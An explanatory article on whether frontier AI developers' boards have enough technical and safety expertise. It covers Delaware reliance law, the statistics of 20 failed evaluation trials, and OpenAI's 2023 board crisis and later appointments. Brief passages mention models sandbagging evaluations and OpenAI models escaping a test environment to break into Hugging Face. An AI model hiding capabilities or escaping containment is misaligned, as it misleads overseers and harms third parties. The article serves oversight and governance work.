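# Technical and safety expertise on the boards of frontier AI developers

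## What directors of an AI developer must judge

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a board of directors with legal authority over the company. Directors must now judge whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, whether it could break into well-defended computer systems, and, if so, whether the company should still release it. Many directors come from business, law, finance or public life, and few have built or tested such a model.

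A lack of technical expertise may matter more on an AI developer's board than on an airline's, where most directors cannot fly a plane. AI developers don't have the decades of accident data that airlines can draw on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, acknowledges how hard it is to make safety arguments for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That leaves more to the directors' judgement.

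### What a board does

Delaware's rules matter most for these companies because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and Delaware's attorney general was one of the two who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Anthropic says its board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage the staff. Directors approve strategy and major decisions and can fire the chief executive, but they don't run the tests themselves.

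Directors owe the company loyalty and care. Anthropic's directors must consider more than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A dangerous release would therefore bear directly on the directors' duties even if it made money.

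A board normally acts by majority vote, so one expert among eight directors can persuade the others but cannot block a decision alone. The board can delegate most of its powers over a subject to a committee. Under the Delaware statute, only directors can sit on such a committee, and only human beings can be directors. A developer that wants a virologist to vote on releases must therefore make the virologist a director, and it cannot give a seat to a testing organisation.

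Some boards also admit observers, who attend meetings but have no vote. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, is an observer on the board of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, but a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation appointed him in September 2026.

Outside directors serve part-time and mostly see what management sends them. Managers choose which tests to run, write up the results and decide what goes into the board papers, and they often want to ship the product themselves. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to directors' duties, directors have to rely on subordinates but should review what they receive critically and "not accept it blindly". That is sound advice for reading board papers, but it doesn't help directors get information that managers leave out.

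OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, after warning signs that went back to May. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's commitments as a nonprofit-controlled company, could not tell from public information whether the board's safety committee had heard about the earlier failures. Information sometimes reaches a board without going through executives, but a board can hardly count on that. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote directly to the safety committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety staff.

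### Capability claims and risk claims

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can or cannot do. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A risk claim is a statement about how likely and how severe the harm from a model is, given its safeguards. "Astra can find unknown flaws" is a capability claim, while "We can release Astra with these filters and this monitoring, and serious attacks will remain very unlikely" is a risk claim. The risk claim needs much more evidence, about who would try to misuse the model, how well the filters would hold up against a determined attacker, and how quickly the company would notice misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version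 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires its risk reports to bring together a model's capabilities, the specific ways it might pose a threat, and the measures against those threats, and to explain the company's reasoning on whether the model's benefits justify the risks.

A model's capabilities alone do not determine its risk. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less risky than a weaker one whose safeguards anyone can remove. A popular argument is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so its risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of the published safety policies of 12 developers, calls this an inability argument. The argument is attractive because nobody has to prove that the safeguards work. But the risk claim then depends entirely on the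 capability claim, and if the tests were wrong, there may be little else to prevent harm.

### What kinds of knowledge a board needs, and how it gets them

"AI expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge, though people tend to speak of it as one thing that a director has or lacks. Technical expertise is working knowledge of how developers build, train and test models. Safety expertise is research or evaluation experience with how models cause harm or behave in ways their developers did not intend, and with the safeguards against this. Someone can have the first without the second, for example after ten years of making models faster without ever testing whether one would help a user poison someone.

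Security is a separate area of expertise that covers how an intruder might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape. Even a brilliant safety researcher may have no board experience, which is easy to underrate. It includes knowing how to gather evidence, take legal advice, run a process, and deal with a chief executive who wants a quick decision.

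The most direct way to get this expertise onto a board is to elect a director who has it. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. A director with that kind of experience can ask follow-up questions when an answer is evasive, and can vote on the board's decisions.

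A board can also concentrate its expertise in a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). Stelling and colleagues found independent checks on safety decisions largely absent from the 12 policies, seven of which scored zero on internal audit. A committee of directors is also limited to its members' knowledge unless it brings in help.

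A board may get help from an adviser, a specialist who informs directors but has no vote. It can appoint one quickly, even for a single question, but it matters whom the adviser works for. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under the framework, outside experts may give opinions on a proposed release, but they give them to the Safety Advisory Group, a body inside the company. Directors who hear those opinions only in management's summary still lack independent advice.

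An outside reviewer can examine the developer's evidence and report its own judgement, but a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

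### Twenty failures out of twenty

In a hypothetical case, management tells the board that a new model attempted a dangerous task 20 times and failed every time. Management recommends releasing it.

This sounds like "the model can't do it", but the result is much weaker than that. Call the model's true success rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^20 equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

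p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A model that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. If it succeeded one time in ten, for example, it would fail all 20 trials with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the board would see the same result.

A success rate of one in ten is also not small when a user can try again, since ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. More trials lower the upper bound on the rate slowly. It takes 59 straight failures to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. The true rate may be zero, but twenty trials can't show that.

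None of this requires knowledge of AI. A director who is comfortable with numbers, or who knows someone who is, could ask how many trials there were and what success rate they rule out. The director could also ask who ran the trials and whether those people report to the executive who wants the release. The best question for a layperson is probably what result would have stopped the release. If management had decided in advance that two successes would stop it, the test was a real one. If nobody had decided this in advance, it is hard to know what the board would have heard after three successes.

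One harder question is whether the staff got the best performance the model could give. Evaluators try to do this by giving the model good tools and instructions, letting it retry, and perhaps training it further on the task, a process they call elicitation. A model that does badly with a careless prompt may do well with a careful one. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since outsiders may later find better techniques. On that view, the 14% is an upper bound only for the set-up the staff used.

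Directors must judge whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Stelling and colleagues note that AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and Anthropic's policy takes into account that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. An upper bound calculated from test results assumes that each trial is a fair sample of what the model would do in real use. If the model fails on purpose whenever it notices an evaluation, it will show zero successes in 20,000 trials just as it would in 20, and the calculated upper bound on its success rate will be very low but wrong.

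Directors must also judge whether the task resembles real misuse. OpenAI's pre-release tests measure proxies, which are stand-ins for the danger that are practical to test at scale. For biological and chemical weapons, its middle risk tier concerns whether a model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic training. A model that fails to complete the whole task alone could still be very good at telling a novice why a step went wrong, so even twenty failed solo attempts would be little evidence of how much it helps novices.

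A lay director could and should memorise these questions too, but would have trouble judging the answers. Suppose the head of evaluations replies that the team used a version of the model without refusal training, gave it a standard set of tools and took the best of five attempts. A person who has run such evaluations may know at once whether that was thorough or perfunctory, or know what to ask next. A generalist can only judge whether the speaker seems confident, which is weak evidence. This is the strongest argument for giving the board access to a specialist, though it doesn't settle whether that person needs a vote.

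### Relying on experts under Delaware law

Delaware law does not require directors to have any of this knowledge. It lets a company set qualifications for directors in its charter or bylaws, so a developer could reserve a seat for a safety researcher.

Under section 141(e) of the statute, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected in relying on reports from anyone else if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expert competence and the company, or someone acting for it, selected that person with reasonable care. The section also applies by default to nonprofits without stock.

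As the statute is worded, those two conditions apply only to outsiders. For a report from the company's own evaluation team, good faith is enough. This is a little awkward for AI developers, because the in-house team usually knows the model best but also works for the people who want to sell it.

Directors who rely on expert reports seem fairly well protected from personal liability. According to Perkins Coie's *Board Duties*, such reliance has traditionally allowed directors to show good faith and due care whatever their own qualifications, though it is not a safe harbour. Lexplug's *Brehm v. Eisner*, a summary of a 2000 Delaware Supreme Court decision about executive pay at Disney, says that a shareholder can overcome this defence only by pleading specific facts showing that the directors' reliance was not in good faith or was grossly negligent.

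Lawyers disagree about how far Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors. Atkins (2014) argued in *Reliance by Directors* that the section, as courts apply it, gives conscientious directors too little protection. Uebler argued in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that even directors with a personal interest in a decision should be able to use it. That would matter at a company whose directors include its founders.

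Directors who rely on an expert still need grounds for thinking that the person is an expert in the right subject. A contractor who is good at tricking models past their safeguards may know nothing about toxins. Directors also have to watch how the company chooses its experts. Courts normally defer to a board's business decisions, but the law professor Stephen Bainbridge argues, according to the National Law Review, that the "reasonable care" wording seems to remove that deference from the selection of an outside expert.

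Directors must also rely in good faith, which *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes as both the most important requirement and the trickiest. In the invented case, a generalist who accepts the 0/20 slide and sees no warning signs is probably safe. A former evaluator who can see that the elicitation was poor, but votes yes anyway, would have a harder time claiming good faith. If that inference is right, the section protects directors least on the subjects they know best, and it gives a cautious board no legal reason to recruit someone who would recognize the slide's flaws.

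Directors can't leave it to an expert to decide how much risk to accept, and they can't simply look the answer up in company policy. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and found that many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with nothing measurable behind them. An evaluator can tell the board that the upper bound is 14% and how far to trust that figure. The directors then have to vote on whether 14% is low enough, which depends on how harmful the task is, what the safeguards would catch and what the release is worth.

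## OpenAI's board up to the crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI announced that it had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors had signed the decision the day before. More than 750 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Within days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

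Outsiders know an unusual amount about this board because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, first sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned several former directors under oath, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard some of the testimony in May 2026. This evidence calls for some caution, because Musk's side wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy and the directors who fired him had an interest in defending their decision. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board.

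### Nine directors, then six

The board began 2023 with nine members, three of them OpenAI employees. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left early in the year, and Will Hurd left that summer while running for president.

| Director | Background | Main kind of expertise | Start of 2023 | 17 November 2023, before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive; earlier ran Y Combinator, which funds start-ups | Start-ups and business | Yes | Yes |
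| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chair; earlier chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company | Technical, mainly engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist; a leading researcher in deep learning | Technical, with some safety research from 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; earlier Facebook's chief technology officer | Software and running a technology company | Yes | Yes |
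| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and AI educator | Technology business | Yes | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | AI policy, including safety | Yes | Yes |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn; investor and Microsoft director | Business and board experience | Yes | No |
| Will Hurd | Former CIA officer and member of Congress | National security and public office | Yes | No |
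| Shivon Zilis | Former AI investor at Bloomberg Beta; executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company | Investing in AI companies | Yes | No |

At least one of the six remaining directors, OpenAI's chief scientist, understood the technology. None of the three who left had built a frontier model, so their departures raised the share of directors with hands-on technical expertise from two in nine to two in six. The board lost Hoffman, its most experienced company director; Hurd, its only former legislator; and Zilis, who had spent years judging AI companies as investments.

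However, both technical experts worked for the company whose claims the board had to check. Sutskever also owned about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* by the journalist Alex Heath, who read thousands of pages of the unsealed evidence. None of the outside directors who stayed had trained or tested a frontier model. D'Angelo came closest, as an engineer whose company sold a product built on other developers' models.

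The departures also made it possible for the board to act against Altman. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which contains a large part of his testimony). He said this wasn't feasible until a series of quick departures left most of the board "not obviously friendly with Sam".

By vote count alone, the smaller board made it harder to remove Altman, assuming he and Brockman would always have voted no. With nine directors, a majority was five, so Altman's opponents could have lost two of the other seven. With six directors, a majority was four, so they needed all of the other four. The three outside directors therefore could not fire the chief executive without the vote of the chief scientist, who worked under him. Which directors left seems to have mattered more than how many.

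The directors had been trying to add members and had discussed adding an AI safety specialist. Heath names four candidates who worked on AI safety: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked", and generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background instead. None of the four joined before the crisis, and Christiano was not appointed until 2026.

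There was a case for Altman's preference, since the board had just lost Hoffman and would soon badly need people who had handled a corporate crisis. But a second safety-minded outsider would also have made it easier to outvote him, and the testimony doesn't show how much each consideration motivated him. McCauley said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns" about Altman.

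### How news reached the outside directors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She said she wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness and who had not taken part in Altman's firing, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". She said this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally.

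"The board didn't know" applies to the outside directors. Altman and Brockman, who ran the company, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, also sat on the board and presumably knew. The outside directors got no notice despite having these three insiders as colleagues. The 2023 departures cannot explain this, because Hoffman was still a director at the time.

A manager might in good faith have thought ChatGPT too minor to bring to the board, since OpenAI had billed it as a research preview and hardly anyone expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. That explanation is weaker for the disputes about safety review, where the directors had been given information that turned out to be doubtful or wrong.

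Those disputes concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that it had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. McCauley confirmed under oath that this was a factor in Altman's firing. She said another factor was a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint review and that Altman had not disclosed to the directors.

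According to Toner's testimony, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's start-up fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest. He emailed the board and some executives to find out. In the exchange that followed, directors discovered that Altman owned the fund, although he had been presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Information did sometimes reach the outside directors properly. In the summer of 2022 the board watched a demonstration of GPT-4, well before its public release. Toner said D'Angelo became more engaged as a director afterwards, because the technology seemed to be advancing. Demonstrations could help lay directors take AI seriously, since they are easy to arrange and require no knowledge of machine learning. But in April 2023 Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and should probably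 leave. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had started to supervise them more actively.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had said the model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who headed that department, and his account did not match Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered no.

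The claim about what Kwon had said reached the outside directors indirectly. Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who would have to vote on Altman's job as chief executive. When a lawyer asked McCauley about GPT-4 Turbo, she said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

Sutskever hadn't checked it. He testified that he did not speak to Kwon about the matter, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. He had thought he knew at the time, but said "I knew it through secondhand knowledge". Such knowledge could be very useful, he said, but it was "an invitation for further investigation".

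Accounts differ on whether the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer told the jury that Altman released it without one. TokenFeed, a less reliable source than the court record, reports that Murati made sure it went through the review anyway. If so, no unreviewed model reached the public, but Altman still gave his chief technology officer an account of the legal advice that she found to be false.

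The allegation has proved easier to defend than the way the board obtained it. Murati had dealt with both Altman and Kwon, and she later repeated her account under oath. But in November 2023 the directors had screenshots rather than sworn testimony, and they could have asked Kwon for his own version.

### Technical knowledge

Even if the three outside directors had each spent five years training language models, that probably wouldn't have changed much of this. A machine learning researcher is no more likely than a lawyer to guess that the company is about to launch a chatbot. To find out whether a committee approved three enhancements or one, a director needs the committee's minutes, which a safety researcher or a careful accountant might well have asked to see.

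Sutskever is the best evidence that technical knowledge was not enough. He knew more about these models than almost anyone and worked at OpenAI, yet he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the company's own safety review. Little of his knowledge seems to have reached the lay directors, who rarely talked to him. He testified that he had not interacted very often in 2023 with Toner before their conversation about Altman, or with McCauley, whom he saw at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings.

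One of OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever whether he viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. His own lawyer objected, the two lawyers argued about whether the question was relevant, and the questioning moved on without a recorded answer. It would be unfair to treat the lack of an answer as a no. Shortly before, Sutskever had said that Toner and McCauley seemed to have some familiarity with OpenAI's operations, but that it was hard for him to assess.

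Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, was more favourable. She testified that she worried the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the previous ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner was an AI policy researcher, and in October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Both women on the board probably knew AI safety far better than a typical company director, but neither had a background in testing models for dangerous behaviour.

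It isn't clear how much even that experience could have settled in 2023. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson and colleagues took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. According to a VentureBeat headline, Sutskever also called deep learning alchemy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed and defended the field as real engineering.

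Toner's remark seems to favor having expert directors, at least when a board has to decide whether a safety review was done well, not just whether it took place. The less standard the tests are, the more the board needs someone who can tell careful work from careless work. The remark could also support the opposite view, because if nobody has a reliable test, even an expert can't give the board a reliable answer, and there is less to gain from having one.

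The outside directors almost never got as far as judging sound evidence about a model, so their competence at assessing capability and risk claims is mostly unknown. No one has testified that management gave them such evidence and they misread it, and only that would show that ignorance of AI was the problem. Toner has consistently denied that a technical matter led to Altman's firing, and she disputed speculation that an advance in AI had frightened the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Murati said that her concerns about Altman were "completely management related".

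### Information from management

The events before the firing fit much better with the board having received bad information from management. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. At the trial, she described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that other people at the company were copying his behaviour.

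Altman rejects this. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Most of his accusers had either voted to fire him or supplied material for the case against him.

Still, the witnesses didn't all want the same thing. Murati worked for Altman's return that November and was the first to sign the employees' letter. Zilis sent him a friendly message after he lost his job. Sutskever also signed the letter, yet he confirmed in court that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". These three supported Altman, or at least wished him well, after he lost his job, which would be odd if the witnesses were all simply settling scores. The board's outside members read about the ChatGPT launch on Twitter, so the board was badly informed regardless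 of Altman's character or whether anyone meant harm.

A director doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that a CEO shouldn't skip a safety review and lie about it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point at the trial, where he testified for Musk's side as an expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. When one of OpenAI's lawyers pressed him on his limited knowledge of AI, he replied that he didn't need any to evaluate what a nonprofit's directors must do. Schizer was charging $1,500 an hour and answering hypothetical questions, but he seems right on this point.

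The directors share some of the blame with management. They had known since November 2022 that the executives weren't telling them enough, and they had about a year to act. They could, for instance, have required written notice before every major release or had the Deployment Safety Board send its decisions directly to them. The former directors describe no such rule in their published testimony. Toner's remark that she was used to being uninformed reflects badly on Altman and, to a lesser extent, on the board.

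### Board experience

Asked to assess the process the board had followed in removing Altman, Sutskever said it was rushed because the board was inexperienced. When the lawyer asked in what, he said, "In board matters." He can't have meant length of service, since McCauley had been a director for five years and Sutskever was not new to the board either.

The details support what he said. The board did ask for evidence, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him for screenshots, but most or all of them came from Murati. The memo repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever never asked about it. Sutskever also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had essentially been fired from Stripe. He never asked Brockman because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

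The memo suggested that the directors talk to people including the OpenAI researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. Field and Lopatto report in the same live coverage that Toner confirmed at the trial that the board gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to tell his side, did not pull their personnel files, and sought no input from Microsoft, other investors, or customers.

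Some of the haste was understandable. Sutskever left Altman off the memo's distribution list because he believed that, if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email for fear of leaks. The directors could not question executives without risking that one of them would warn Altman. A more experienced board would probably have hired outside lawyers to interview the main witnesses quickly and in confidence. OpenAI's board hired a law firm to investigate only after the crisis, when new directors had taken over.

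The board also had no workable plan for the days after the firing. It made Murati interim chief executive without confirming that she would defend the decision. Toner complained that Murati was "remarkably passive" and unwilling to tell her team that her own evidence had contributed to the firing. The board replaced Murati within two days. Sutskever testified that on the same weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner called the merger an option worth considering among a set of difficult ones, but it did not happen.

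Murati said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Lopatto reports that Altman testified that he told the directors, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." Altman is not neutral, but the employees' letter made a similar complaint. The board's problems in the year before the firing came mostly from unreliable information, while those during the firing came mostly from inexperience. The two also made each other worse when directors who no longer trusted Altman turned to a different insider's account and checked it about as little as they had once checked his.

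### Khosla's criticism and the directors' reply

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' credentials in an opinion piece for The Information soon after the firing. He argued that titles like Toner's at Georgetown can create a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurial innovation works. He also blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. He wrote that effective altruism, when misapplied, could have set back enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

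Khosla's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the directors knowing too little about AI. Whether firing a founder succeeds depends largely on how other people react. The staff have to stay, the investors have to accept it, and a successor has to hold the company together. Studying AI policy gives no practice at predicting these reactions, and the directors predicted them very badly. Sutskever said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. He then withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

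The argument holds even for someone who cares only about safety, not Khosla's investment. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have lost control over their work. Instead, Altman returned, and two of the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. A founder or a veteran company director might have warned the board that such an outcome was likely.

But Khosla's description doesn't fit most of the four board members who voted to fire Altman. D'Angelo had run Quora for years and had been a senior executive at Facebook, Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Only Toner really matches it. Khosla also assumed that fear of existential risk had driven the decision, which the later testimony gives little reason to believe.

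The former directors' reply mainly addresses that assumption. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). She said the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. By her account, four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what their chief executive told them, and no board can work like that. This is an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, and it doesn't require any particular philosophy or view about the benefits of AI.

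Toner and McCauley later went further, writing in The Economist in 2024 that, based on their experience, "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". On this view, better credentials would not have saved the board, because employees with valuable shares and an investor ready to hire them all could overrule any set of directors. This argument is serious but also convenient for directors who handled the firing poorly, and a better-prepared board would at least have made the staff's choice harder.

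Part of the dispute was about the board's purpose rather than its competence. Khosla judged the directors by whether they had served a founder and his company, while Toner stressed that OpenAI's nonprofit mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, came first. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

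## OpenAI's board since the crisis

When Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, OpenAI's new board had three directors. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the two directors who had helped build frontier models, had left the board.

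Taylor and D'Angelo are engineers, and each had been chief technology officer of Facebook. But neither had trained a frontier model or tested one for dangerous behaviour, and Summers is an economist. The number of directors with hands-on technical expertise had fallen from two of six to none of three.

### Who joined, and what they knew

OpenAI first addressed the old board's other weakness, inexperience. In March 2024, Altman regained his seat and three new directors joined, NTD reported. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been president of Sony Entertainment, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Desmond-Hellmann is also an oncologist, which probably helps her understand tests related to biological weapons. Still, none of the seven directors had technical or safety expertise in AI.

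Soon after Altman's return, the technology entrepreneur Tom Chavez proposed in The Information that OpenAI recruit a neuroscientist, a political strategist, a philosopher of mind, an ethicist specialising in data and a computer scientist who also knew other fields. A philosopher of mind would seem to add little to a judgement about whether 20 failed trials show that a model is harmless. An ethicist is easier to justify, because how much risk to accept is partly a question of values. A neuroscientist might have helped with chatbots' effects on users' mental health, which later became part of the board's safety work. But Chavez's list included no security specialist and no professional model tester. OpenAI has since appointed a computer scientist, but nobody who obviously fits the other four descriptions.

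Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the board in June 2024. His security expertise doesn't cover how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first machine-learning safety researcher on the rebuilt board. He joined in August 2024, almost nine months after the firing. In that time OpenAI had no director with AI safety expertise, so Rosie Campbell's worry about the new directors was well founded.

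OpenAI (2024) said that Kolter's research had produced the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that small malicious changes to an input provably cannot change the output. In 2023 his team also showed that a computer could search for ways past the safeguards of large language models. This work is very relevant to judging safeguards but less relevant to judging whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, and Kolter would need help with that question like any other director.

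The next appointments were from finance. Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. According to OpenAI, he is a former lawyer and former lead director of Goldman Sachs who sits on the board of the asset manager BlackRock. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of two bank CEOs, David Vélez of the Latin American digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw their appointment as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027.

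OpenAI announced the bank chiefs on 21 July, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had presumably recruited them well before then, so the timing is weak evidence of its priorities. The bankers' experience may also be useful, because large banks employ risk staff to stop colleagues who make money from taking too much risk. But neither banker could tell the board whether a test of a model was any good.

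The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026, after Summers and Simo had left. His experience in alignment and in testing models for the government complements Kolter's.

The table counts only directors with both technical and safety expertise in AI. Kolter and Christiano each have both, so counting directors with either kind of expertise separately gives the same numbers. Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, and the company had no separate board.

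| Date | Change | Experts on the nonprofit's board | Experts on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo | 0 of 3 | No separate board |
| March 2024 | Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join | 0 of 7 | No separate board |
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins | 0 of 8 | No separate board |
| August 2024 | Kolter joins | 1 of 9 | No separate board |
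| October 2025 | The company gets its own board, without Kolter | 1 | 0 |
| July 2026 | Vélez and Vince join both boards | 1 | 0 |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins the nonprofit's board | 2 | 0 |

### Experts without a vote at the company

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

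The last column contains zeros because OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would not be a director of the company. The rule was meant to make safety oversight more independent. It keeps the chair free of duties to the company's shareholders, but it also took Kolter, the only machine-learning researcher, off the company's board. He can attend all of the board's meetings as an observer.

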